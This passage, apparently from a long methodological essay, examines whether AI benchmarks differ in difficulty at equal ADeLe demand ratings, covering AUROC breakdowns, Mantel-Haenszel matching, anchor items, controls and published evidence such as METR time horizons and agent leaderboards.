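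AUROC needs a similar breakdown because it compares pairs of solved and failed items, some from the same benchmark and others from two different ones. If the benchmarks in the example have 100 items each, A has 75 solved and 25 failed items, and B has 45 solved and 55 failed. That gives 4,350 pairs within benchmarks and 5,250 between them. The table shows the results for three forecasts based only on an item's benchmark. Ties count as half.

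| Forecast | AUROC within benchmarks | AUROC between benchmarks | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% for A, 45% for B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 60% for both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45% for A, 75% for B | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The first forecast has an AUROC of 0.66 even though it cannot rank items within a benchmark. Holding out benchmarks can push AUROC below chance, as in the last forecast. A predictor that repeats the average success rate in its fitting data will forecast 45% for A when fitted only on B, and 75% for B when fitted only on A. This may help explain why, in Zhou and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on held-out benchmarks, a forest that used word embeddings (numerical representations of the words in a question) instead of demand ratings had an AUROC of 0.398.

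If every benchmark in ADeLe had the same success rate, only about 15% of the pairs that AUROC compares would come from within one benchmark, so overall AUROC depends mainly on comparisons between benchmarks. If, on held-out benchmarks, AUROC stays high within benchmarks but drops between them, the predictor still ranks items well within each benchmark but misjudges the benchmarks' relative difficulty. Either a benchmark-specific offset or a wrong estimate of how much a demand matters would have this effect.

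### Step 4: Compare matched items

The Mantel-Haenszel method is a simpler check that requires no model of how benchmarks differ. It came from biostatistics in 1959, and test designers later adopted it to compare how two groups of equally able people answer a question. Here it compares items from two benchmarks, matched on their demands. An analyst sorts the items into bands by their forecast from a demand-based predictor, then counts successes and failures for each benchmark in each band. The predictor should be fitted to other benchmarks so that it cannot have learned the offset under test.

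In this invented example, one AI model attempts 170 items from each benchmark.

| Forecast | A solved | A failed | B solved | B failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 2.25 |
| Low | 6 | 14 | 16 | 84 | 2.25 |
| All items | 126 | 44 | 52 | 118 | 6.50 |

The odds ratio is the odds of success on A divided by the odds on B. The method combines the bands as follows, where *n* is the number of items in a band:

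odds ratio = Σ (A solved × B failed / n) / Σ (A failed × B solved / n)

This gives 16.2 / 7.2, or 2.25. Its logarithm is 0.81, so B is 0.81 harder in log-odds at equal forecasts. Without matching, B looks 1.87 harder, but more than half of that gap comes from its larger share of high-demand items.

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) sets out the conventional cutoffs for such differences in educational testing. Converted to log-odds, a difference below 0.43 is negligible and one above 0.64 is large. A difference of 0.43 would lower a 50% chance of success to about 39%. By these cutoffs, the gap in the example is large, although they were designed for single exam questions, not whole benchmarks.

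The analysis should be run separately for each AI model, so that comparing the results shows which offsets are shared and which are specific to one model. Pooling the models' answers in one table would count each item many times and bring back the false positives described in step 2. The method also assumes that the gap is about the same in every band. If the odds ratio rises or falls steadily from one band to the next, a logistic regression with different slopes describes the data better.

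Matching on the wrong quantity can create false differences. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, after sorting them into three bands by overall tendency to refuse. Some prompts still seemed to work differently for the two developers' models. Matching the models on their tendency to refuse the same type of prompt removed most of these differences. Similarly, two items can have the same overall forecast even though one requires specialist knowledge and the other long reasoning. Analysts should therefore repeat the matching on the demands that matter most for the two benchmarks. Even then, noisy ratings can produce a false offset.

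#### Choosing anchor items

Each matched comparison gives the difference between two benchmarks. To tell which one is unusual, an analyst needs a reference point, such as a set of anchor items. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) shows how a bad anchor distorts results, using an example with five exam questions that applies equally well to five benchmarks. Suppose the benchmarks' true offsets are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst uses items from the fifth benchmark as anchors, the offsets become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three ordinary benchmarks then look easy and the hardest looks normal, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers.

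Setting the average offset to zero does not recover the true values either, giving −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32 and 0.52. Setting the median to zero recovers them here, but only because more than half of the benchmarks have no offset. Differences between offsets do not depend on this choice, so they are safer to report.

The best anchors are items chosen without regard to how models performed on them. They should have carefully checked answers, have never been public, use a plain format, and cover the full range of demands. If no such items exist, analysts can select anchors using the models' results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changes least between languages. This excludes items with unstable rankings but cannot reveal a change in difficulty shared by all items.

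Another approach is purification, which removes suspicious items and repeats the analysis. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) describes a version with three rounds. Each round divides every group of items into up to four difficulty bands and keeps as anchors the items in each band that differ least between model families. The bands ensure that the anchors include both easy and hard items. For a test of benchmark offsets, the bands could be based on demand ratings. Purification still fails if most of the starting items are affected, and Wallin and Huang stress that it works only if the remaining items are free of the differences being tested.

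### Step 5: Run controls

The first control is to shuffle the benchmark labels. The analyst should shuffle them only among items with similar demand profiles, keeping all AI models' answers to an item together, and estimate the offsets again after each of, say, 1,000 shuffles. If the real offsets vary more than those from 95% of the shuffles, chance is unlikely to explain the variation. Shuffling across the whole battery would be a poorer control because it would also remove the differences in demands between benchmarks.

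Shuffling cannot rule out a false offset from noisy ratings, because mixing the items removes false offsets as well as real ones. Simulation is better suited to detecting false offsets. Stewart and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial sets of answers from a fitted model in which the developer made no difference, and they flagged only results more extreme than those that arose by chance in these sets. To test benchmark offsets, an analyst could simulate answers from the demands-only model, including item residuals and realistic rating errors. If the simulated answers produce offsets as large as those observed, rating errors are enough to explain the observed offsets.

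A second control is to split one benchmark into two random halves and treat them as separate benchmarks. The offset between them should be close to zero. If item residuals have a standard deviation of 1, they contribute a standard error of about 0.03 to this offset for MMLU-Pro, which has 5,431 items, and 0.37 for LiveBench's language benchmark, which has 29. If the offsets are often much larger than the method's reported uncertainty, this would indicate that the reported uncertainty is too small.

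Another test is to split a benchmark by subject instead of at random. MMLU-Pro's law and chemistry questions, for example, share a format and a scoring method. If their difficulty differs at equal ratings as much as it does between separate benchmarks, the difficulty that the ratings miss may belong to subjects rather than benchmarks. One can also split a benchmark by a second annotator's ratings, such as DeepSeek-V3's, and compare the halves at equal GPT-4o ratings. Any gap would show that GPT-4o's ratings miss some differences in difficulty even within one benchmark.

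The most informative control is to run the same items under another benchmark's format and scoring. For example, a researcher could add ten answer options to SciBench's open-ended physics questions and remove the options from MMLU-Pro's physics questions. Each question's content stays the same, so comparing its two versions largely cancels its item residual and any errors in its demand ratings. Of the demands, only unguessability should change, and the analysis has to account for it. If SciBench were 0.8 harder than MMLU-Pro at equal ratings when each keeps its own format, but only 0.2 harder when both are open-ended and use the same grader, format and scoring would explain 0.6 of the gap and the remaining 0.2 would have another cause.

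This control needs new model runs, and changing a question can have side effects. New answer options may be too easy to eliminate, some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, and a model that memorised the original may not recognise the new version. Several attempts per item would help separate real changes from random variation. Translated benchmarks are a natural version of this experiment because they change the language of each question but keep its content.

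### How much the number of benchmarks limits the answer

ADeLe's 16,108 items come from only 20 benchmarks and nine source papers. A large benchmark may have enough items to measure its offset, but forecasting results on a new benchmark requires knowing how much offsets typically vary between benchmarks. Each benchmark provides only one observation for estimating that variation.

Suppose the 20 offsets are known exactly and have a standard deviation of 0.4. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.30 to 0.58. If benchmarks from the same paper are so similar that the 20 offsets amount to only nine independent observations, the interval widens to 0.27 to 0.77. A typical offset would move a forecast of 50% by about seven percentage points if the true standard deviation were 0.27, and by about 18 if it were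 0.77.

Unequal benchmark sizes reduce the information further if every item has the same weight. The effective number of benchmarks is 1 / Σ (share of items)², which would be 20 if all the benchmarks were the same size. It is 6.5 for ADeLe and 5.2 for the source papers, mainly because MMLU-Pro is so large. Giving each benchmark equal weight avoids this problem, but the estimates for the smallest benchmarks are very noisy.

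Adding items does little to solve the shortage of benchmarks. If offsets have a standard deviation of 0.4 and item residuals have one of 1, the variance of the average offset is

0.4² / benchmarks + 1² / total items

With 20 benchmarks and 16,000 items, the standard error is 0.090. Doubling the number of items leaves it at 0.090, while spreading the original 16,000 items over 40 benchmarks lowers it to 0.064. Hardy and colleagues find the same pattern when ranking AI models across varied tasks. They estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

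Explaining the offsets is even harder because there are few benchmarks. With 20 independent benchmarks, a feature such as multiple-choice format must have a correlation of at least 0.44 with the offsets to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with nine, at least 0.67. Testing many features would also produce some significant correlations by chance, so it is best to choose a few in advance. Model-specific offsets have a similar limit, because ADeLe's 15 AI models belong to only three families, from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

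| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier easily names the benchmark from the ratings | A predictor could learn offsets without benchmark names | That any offsets exist |
| Shared offsets improve forecasts for left-out items | Benchmarks differ at equal ratings for models in general | Whether the cause is real difficulty, noisy ratings or a poor choice of f_m |
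| Model-specific offsets improve them further | Some models do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks | Whether memorisation, a missing skill or test conditions are responsible |
| The pooled calibration error is near zero | Forecasts are right on average within each forecast range | That forecasts are right for each benchmark |
| Signed errors are near zero for every held-out source | The ratings transfer well between these sources | That they would transfer to a very different kind of task |
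| AUROC drops between held-out benchmarks but not within them | The predictor misjudges the benchmarks' relative difficulty | Whether the cause is an offset or a wrong estimate of a demand's effect |
| The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is far from 1 for most models | The gap remains between items with similar forecasts | Which of the two benchmarks is unusual |
| Real offsets vary more than those from shuffled labels | Chance is an unlikely explanation | That the ratings are free of noise or bias |
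| Random halves of one benchmark often differ significantly | The method overstates its precision | Anything about differences between benchmarks |
| The gap disappears when both benchmarks use the same format and scoring | Format or scoring caused most of the gap | Which of the two mattered, unless they were changed separately |

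## What existing studies show about differences between benchmarks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test for benchmark offsets at matched ADeLe demands. The most likely place for such a test is the supplement to the *Nature* paper, where Zhou and colleagues discuss why their forecasts are imperfect. They list lucky guesses, memorised items, randomness in the models' answers, sensitivity to wording, and mistakes by the automated graders and annotators. They treat all of these as noise in individual items, but memorisation and grading mistakes can cluster in particular benchmarks, which would create offsets.

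Zhou and colleagues also tried many variants of their predictor, none of which used the benchmark's name as an input. One variant pooled the results of all 15 AI models and used the AI model's name as an extra input, which made almost no difference on new items. Zhou and colleagues plot the accuracy of two model families on each of the 20 benchmarks, but they do not compare these accuracies with what the demand ratings imply. For held-out benchmarks, they report one AUROC and one calibration error per AI model, with no breakdown by benchmark.

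Later work has mostly assumed that demand levels are comparable across benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes ADeLe as a bank of items in which otherwise different tasks become comparable through absolute scales. Prunty and colleagues paid more attention to coverage. Their target mix of demand levels combined the mix found in real tasks, with a weight of 0.7, and an even spread over all levels, with a weight of 0.3. The even spread ensures that rare, high demands appear, so a predictor has to extrapolate less often, but it does not show whether datasets differ at equal demands. They also found that their two annotators disagreed mainly because they used some scales slightly differently, not because of random noise. This difference creates no offset between datasets if it is the same in all of them.

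One paper did check ADeLe's levels against an outside standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) estimates the share *p* of the world's population that would answer an item correctly, partly by having language models extrapolate from the people who took the test. It then converts that share into a level:

empirical level = −log₁₀(*p* / √10)

An item is at level 1 if 32% of people would solve it and at level 2 if 3.2% would. The paper compares these levels with the annotated ones on each dimension's dominant slice. For volume and attention, difficulty rose much faster than the annotated level. For comprehension, people's success hardly fell as the annotated level rose. The same annotated level can therefore correspond to different difficulty for people on different dimensions, so two benchmarks that depend on different abilities could differ in difficulty for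 people even if their highest levels match. A predictor that learns a separate effect for each demand can account for this. Because the paper compares dimensions, it doesn't show whether items with the same demand profile differ in difficulty between benchmarks.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It is most informative where the studies matched items closely on what they demand.

### ADeLe on held-out tasks and benchmarks

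Zhou and colleagues tested three predictors under three conditions. In the easiest condition, they trained each predictor on 90% of the items and used it to predict results on the other 10%, so the training data usually included other items from the same benchmark. In the next, they held out whole tasks, such as one subject of MMLU-Pro. In the hardest, they held out whole benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 AI models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

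| Predictor | Measure | New items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on demand ratings | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest on demand ratings | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | Calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
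| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

The two alternatives to the demand-based random forest use the text of the question. One is a random forest whose inputs are the averaged embeddings of the question's words. The other is a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained further to predict success. This training took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each AI model, while the demand-based forest took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

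On new items from familiar benchmarks, the fine-tuned Llama ranked items as well as the demand-based forest. On held-out benchmarks, the demand-based forest kept 73% of its advantage over chance, the fine-tuned Llama kept 56%, and the embeddings kept none. This is good evidence that demand ratings do more than identify the benchmark, since a predictor that only recognised benchmarks would have failed on unfamiliar ones. It does not show that the ratings capture all the differences between benchmarks, because a predictor can outperform the others and still be moderately wrong about every new benchmark.

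The demand-based forest lost 0.029 in AUROC when Zhou and colleagues held out tasks, and a further 0.063 when they held out benchmarks. Offsets would produce this pattern, because the forest can learn how hard MMLU-Pro's format and scoring are from 13 of its subjects when the 14th is held out, but not when the whole benchmark is. However, a whole benchmark probably also differs more from the training data in its demands than a single task does, which could produce the same pattern.

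#### Thin coverage or an offset

Zhou and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to thin coverage. A forest trained without a benchmark as distinctive as ChemLLMBench has few training items like those it must predict. They also point to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves too few failures by the strongest models to learn from. They expect that better coverage of the demand space could make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar ones.

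A benchmark-specific offset would lower AUROC and raise calibration error, as would extrapolation to new combinations of demands. Suppose a random forest predicts that an AI model will score 65% on a held-out chemistry benchmark, and the model scores 50%. If no training item combined advanced chemistry with long calculations, the forest had to extrapolate from items with only one of these demands, which could explain the 15-point error. The error could equally come from an offset, for example if the grader rejects correct chemical formulas in an unusual notation. Comparing errors on items that have counterparts with similar demands in other benchmarks with errors on items that don't would help to separate the two explanations, but averaging over all held-out items cannot.

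Zhou and colleagues cite the low calibration error as support for their explanation. This support is weak, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when results are pooled. Cancellation is especially likely here, because the forecast for a held-out benchmark reflects the average difficulty of the others. It will tend to be too high for unusually hard benchmarks and too low for unusually easy ones.

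A rough calculation shows how large offsets would have to be to explain the whole loss. Imagine that each attempt has a hidden score and succeeds if the score is above zero. If forecasts and hidden scores are jointly normal, and the AI model solves half of the items, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(*r* / √2)

where *r* is the correlation between the forecast and the hidden score. An AUROC of 0.839 corresponds to *r* = 0.72, and 0.747 corresponds to *r* = 0.54. The forecasts therefore explain about 52% of the variance on familiar benchmarks and 29% on held-out ones, a loss of 23 percentage points. If the 48% that the forest cannot explain even on familiar benchmarks is pure chance, it has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, in log-odds. The lost 23% then has a variance of about 1.56, and a standard deviation of 1.25.

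An offset of 1.25 would reduce a 50% chance of success to 22%. This is large compared with, for example, the 0.17 to 0.51 that Singh measured for memorisation, so thin coverage probably explains at least part of the loss. But the loss is large enough to include offsets of 0.4 or 0.5.

#### Differences between AI models

The drop in AUROC was much larger for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. AUROC was lower on held-out benchmarks than on new items by an average of 0.13 for the six reasoning models and 0.05 for the other nine.

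A shortage of hard items does not explain this difference well. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model solved almost the same share of the battery, 71% and 70%, but AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.828 to 0.691 for the DeepSeek model. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 56% of the items and o1 solved 84%, yet their AUROCs fell by similar amounts, 0.137 and 0.143.

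Thin coverage alone does not explain the difference between models either, because all 15 AI models attempted the same items with the same ratings. The relation between demands and success may be harder to extrapolate for reasoning models. Alternatively, long reasoning may help more on some benchmarks than on others with the same ratings, which would give reasoning models a shared offset specific to them. A plain weighted sum of the ratings shows the same split, with an AUROC on held-out benchmarks of 0.814 for GPT-4o but only 0.607 for o1.

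The forest's calibration error for o1 barely changed, from 0.011 on new items to 0.015 on held-out benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it rose from 0.014 to 0.058. The low error for o1 does not show that the forest can identify which items o1 is more likely to answer correctly, because a predictor that gave every item the AI model's average success rate would have perfect pooled calibration and no ability to rank items.

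#### What the other predictors add

Some variants in the supplement suggest that the full set of ratings helps the forest learn about particular benchmarks. All figures in the table are average AUROCs.

| Inputs | New items | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demands and unguessability | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative inputs | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
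| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All, as a weighted sum | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| All, with DeepSeek-V3's ratings | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| All, with Llama-3.1-8B's ratings | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

Going from six inputs to all 19 raised AUROC by 0.028 on new items but by only 0.005 on held-out benchmarks. For o1, the forest with six inputs did better on held-out benchmarks than the forest with 19, at 0.737 compared with 0.710. The other 13 inputs evidently help mostly on familiar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason and add that the best inputs may differ between benchmarks. If they do differ, the effect of a demand varies between benchmarks, which is a difference in slope rather than a constant offset.

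The predictor that compares abilities with demands through a fixed formula cannot learn a benchmark's success rate, because only the abilities and the type of average can be adjusted. With the best type of average, it had an AUROC of 0.757 over the whole battery, close to the forest's 0.747 on held-out benchmarks. For GPT-4o, both figures are 0.826. The forest's clear lead over the formula on benchmarks seen in training thus disappears on held-out ones. This too suggests that some of the lead may have come from patterns specific to particular benchmarks, although the forest could also have learned less about how demands combine when benchmarks were held out.

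The choice of annotator hardly affected the drop in AUROC from new items to held-out benchmarks, which was 0.092 with GPT-4o's ratings, 0.096 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.089 with those of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The drop is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk in GPT-4o's ratings, but rating noise shared by all three annotators could still contribute.

All of these results come from AI models released by early 2025. Since o1 already solved most of the battery, current models would probably fail few items, and faulty answer keys would cause a larger share of those failures. Offsets for current models could therefore differ in size and cause from those for the 15 models in the study.

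### The same items in different languages

Translated items are more similar to their originals than items from two ordinary benchmarks are to each other, so an item and its translation should have nearly the same demand profile. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses 250 mathematics problems from MGSM in each of 11 languages and 400 questions from a translated version of MMLU in each of seven languages. About 100 language models answered each set.

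On MGSM, an average of 48.3% of items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU, the average was 31.8%, ranging from 21% to 69%. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. For a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, these shifts in difficulty changed the chance of success by about 22 percentage points over both benchmarks, and by about 38 points for the items with significant differences.

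The analysis relies on anchor items, so it cannot show whether a whole benchmark became harder in Swahili. Large shifts in individual items can also leave a benchmark's average difficulty almost unchanged. If the MGSM shifts are normally distributed around zero, their average size of 1.14 log-odds implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Across 250 items, independent shifts would then typically change the benchmark's average difficulty by only about 0.09 log-odds.

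The results show how strongly an item's difficulty depends on features that a demand profile leaves out. The size of the effect varies with the material. Difficulty rankings of MGSM items correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but at 0.19 between French and Telugu. On MMLU, agreement between languages was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for other subjects, on an index where 1 means identical rankings. If the same holds for differences between benchmarks, an offset estimated from science questions may not apply to questions on law or history.

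Translating MGSM items affected their slopes, or how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones, even more than their difficulty. In a statistical model that gives each item its own slope, agreement across languages was moderate for difficulty (an index of 0.53) and much lower for slope (0.19), so a constant offset cannot describe the effect of translation.

All the models in the study have fewer than 20 billion parameters. Larger models are usually better at Swahili and Telugu, so their shifts may well be smaller.

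### Human completion time as the only demand

Some researchers describe tasks by a single demand, the time a skilled person needs. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, uses this to define a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon is an ability in the sense used for ADeLe, measured in minutes and hours. METR's original tasks came from three collections of software and research work and took people between one second and 16 hours. Time horizons on these tasks doubled about every seven months.

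A model's time horizon appears to differ between fields, which suggests that human time does not capture everything that makes tasks hard for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares fields by estimating time horizons on additional benchmarks. In preliminary results, time horizons were roughly similar for software, science questions and mathematics contests, but about a hundred times shorter on OSWorld, where agents operate a computer through its graphical interface. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) states that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

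METR still takes this view on its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page describes similar exponential trends across domains but different absolute time horizons, and it predicts a range of several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Constant offsets would produce this pattern, because an offset moves the whole curve without changing its growth rate. Similar growth rates are therefore no evidence that two sets of tasks are equally hard. For instance, the doubling time stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) updated its tasks and testing software in January, although the comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

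Differences between domains are also much larger than METR's statistical uncertainty. METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about four times the estimate, while the gap for OSWorld is a factor of about 100.

This is the clearest known case of tasks with equal ratings and very different difficulty, but it is weak evidence about ADeLe. Clicking the right button on a crowded screen takes a person a second, but it needs visual skills that many language models lack. Human time does not measure that demand, and adding a rubric for it might remove most of the gap. The case therefore shows what happens when ratings omit an important demand, but not how much of the gap would remain after ADeLe's 18 ratings. The comparison also depends on human times for benchmarks that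 had not recorded them in METR's way. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) object in *BRIDGE* that this approach relies on rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about the tasks.

#### BRIDGE

Liu and colleagues predicted human times from AI results. They collected successes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, and fitted an item response model in which each task has its own difficulty and slope. For METR's tasks, they then fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The line explained 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

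The study used this line to estimate human times for tasks outside METR's collection. If those tasks were harder for AI models than METR tasks of the same length, the estimates would be too long. The study therefore tests for benchmark offsets, with human time as the only demand.

On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition challenges, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the fastest human team's time. On SWE-bench Verified, human annotators had sorted the tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median estimate rose with each band and roughly matched the band's times. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 also estimated times from the task descriptions, but their estimates were too long on Cybench and did not separate the longer bands on SWE-bench Verified.

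These results rule out a very large offset but not a moderate one. On the BRIDGE scale, a factor of two in time corresponds to 0.85 units of difficulty. For a task with a slope of 1, that much added difficulty lowers the log-odds of success by 0.85, which would reduce a 50% chance of success to 30%. An offset of nearly this size on Cybench could leave most estimates within the accepted range. A hundredfold gap like the one for OSWorld would be 5.6 units.

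The selection of tasks also favoured a good match. Liu and colleagues included only the Cybench tasks that at least one AI model had solved, since nobody can reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. This removed the tasks most likely to be harder for AI than expected from their human times. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified also involve software and security, like much of METR's collection, so the study does not contradict METR's finding of large differences between more distant domains. The other two benchmarks, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (professional tasks from 44 occupations), are a weaker test because Liu and colleagues had no human times to check the estimates against.

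Success fell more steeply with estimated human time on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval. Even if the four sets of tasks were equally hard on average, a predictor that assumed the same slope for all of them would be wrong about their easiest and hardest tasks.

### Comparisons without demand ratings

Other studies compare benchmarks without measuring the demands of their items. These studies can show how much benchmarks differ in total and whether particular AI models do unusually well on particular benchmarks, but the items' demands may explain much of either effect.

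*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) constructs a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using ten anchor benchmarks to put older and newer models on one scale. The anchors work only if each benchmark is equally hard for older and newer models of the same overall capability. To test this, the paper matches models on ability. Its main check compares models from before and after each benchmark's release, but it could not be run for seven of the ten anchors because no earlier models were available. A second check, which groups models by calendar year, flagged six of the nine anchors it could test.

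WeirdML, one of the anchors, had results for 161 models, 25 of them older than the benchmark. The test found no constant shift between the older and newer models (p = 0.57) but a clear difference overall (p = 0.0009), which suggests that the gap varied with capability. The paper treats flagged benchmarks as possibly contaminated, but a benchmark could also be flagged because it depends on a skill, such as long-form reasoning, that has improved faster than overall capability. Ratings of the benchmark's demands would help distinguish these explanations.

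#### Agent leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues give the most direct estimates of how much difficulty varies between benchmarks and how much of that variation is specific to one AI model. Their data cover 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds on 1,117 tasks from nine agent benchmarks. The table shows the main standard deviations, in log-odds.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
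| Benchmark | 2.45 | 1.39 to 4.21 |
| Task within a benchmark | 2.41 | 2.25 to 2.58 |
| AI model | 0.78 | 0.52 to 1.07 |
| Benchmark and AI model | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Benchmark and scaffold | 0.69 | 0.06 to 1.43 |
| Benchmark, AI model and scaffold | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.79 |
| Task and AI model | 0.88 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Task and scaffold | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |

Benchmarks differ in average difficulty about as much as tasks within one benchmark do, so the benchmark explains about half of the variance in task difficulty. The interval around this estimate is wide because there are only nine benchmarks. Much of the difference between benchmarks may come from the demands of their tasks, since competitive programming problems probably demand more than customer-service requests.

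The combination of benchmark and AI model comes closer to the model-specific offset. With its standard deviation of 0.52, a typical deviation could lower a 50% chance of success to about 37%. Some of this variation reflects real differences in ability, such as one AI model being better at programming and another at using websites. Demand ratings could explain that part, so the standard deviation would probably be smaller at matched demands. Still, the variance for the combination is 44% of the variance between AI models in general, which is large enough to matter. A standard deviation of 0.12, the lower end of the interval, would have little practical importance.

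The scaffold adds further benchmark-specific variation. For a fixed pair of AI model and scaffold, the three interaction terms that combine the benchmark with the model, the scaffold or both have a joint standard deviation of about 1.0. A prediction based on each benchmark's average difficulty and the pair's general ability could therefore still be off by about one unit on a typical benchmark. However, 11 of the 13 scaffolds ran on only one benchmark each, so the data give little basis for separating a scaffold's effect from its benchmark's.

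#### Factors specific to a benchmark

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for benchmark-specific abilities in the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models on six benchmarks. They used factor analysis, which explains correlations between items by assuming a small number of hidden abilities. In the simplest version, a single general ability explains all the correlations, while the bifactor version adds a factor for each benchmark that is unrelated to the general one.

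On answers left out of the fitting, the version with only a general ability had an AUROC of 0.90, and the bifactor version had 0.95. Some models therefore do consistently better or worse across a benchmark's items than their general ability implies. But a version with six separate factors and no general ability also reached 0.95, so the forecasts alone are no reason to prefer the bifactor version. The bifactor version did fit the correlations between items much better than the six-factor version.

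A benchmark's factor can be a real ability, such as skill in mathematics, rather than a model-specific offset. Many entries on the leaderboard are also modified copies of the same few base models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

The analysis also provides little information about shared offsets, because it uses the correlations between items, and these depend on which models succeed together, not on how many succeed. If every item in one benchmark became one unit harder for all models, success rates would fall, but the estimated factors would stay essentially the same.

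## How benchmark-specific difficulty distorts predictions and ability estimates

An offset distorts claims about absolute performance, such as a forecast score or an ability level, much more than it distorts comparisons between models on the same items. The examples below mostly use offsets of 0.5 to 1.0 in log-odds. Existing studies are consistent with differences of that size between benchmarks but don't establish how common such differences are.

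### Forecasts for a new benchmark

A predictor fitted to old benchmarks contains no information about the offset of a new one. Suppose offsets are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. A forecast of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, and two standard deviations either way give −1 and 1, so the true success rate on items with this forecast could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the standard deviation is 1.0, the range is about 12% to 88%. The table gives the two-standard-deviation ranges for other forecasts, ignoring item residuals.

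| Forecast | Offsets with standard deviation 0.5 | Offsets with standard deviation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% to 40% | 3% to 65% |
| 50% | 27% to 73% | 12% to 88% |
| 80% | 60% to 92% | 35% to 97% |
| 95% | 87% to 98% | 72% to 99% |

The failure rate can change a lot even at high forecasts, where the ranges look narrow. An offset of δ multiplies the odds of failure by e^δ, so an offset of 1.0 multiplies them by 2.7 and raises a forecast failure rate of 5% to 12.5%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their predictor to define areas where a model is safe to operate and to reject tasks that the model would probably fail. Both uses depend on an absolute threshold. An operator who accepts only tasks with a forecast success rate of at least 95% could see more than twice the expected number of failures on an unfamiliar kind of task.

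Forecasting the score of a whole benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because all the items share the offset. If a model is forecast to have a 50% chance of success on each of 10,000 items and the errors are independent, its score should fall between 49% and 51%. An unknown offset with a standard deviation of 0.5 widens that range to between 27% and 73%.

More items from the old benchmarks barely narrow this range. For a new benchmark, the variance of the error in log-odds is roughly

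τ² + τ²/*B* + σ²/*N*

where τ is the standard deviation of the offsets, *B* is the number of old benchmarks, σ is the standard deviation of the item residuals and *N* is the number of old items. The last two terms are the uncertainty about the average offset of the old benchmarks. The first is the new benchmark's own offset. With τ at 0.5, σ at 1, 20 benchmarks and 16,000 items, the standard deviation of the error is 0.512. It is still 0.512 with 32,000 items, and 0.506 with 40 benchmarks. Even with unlimited data from other benchmarks, it would not fall below 0.5. Only information about the new benchmark can reduce it further, such as a few results from it.

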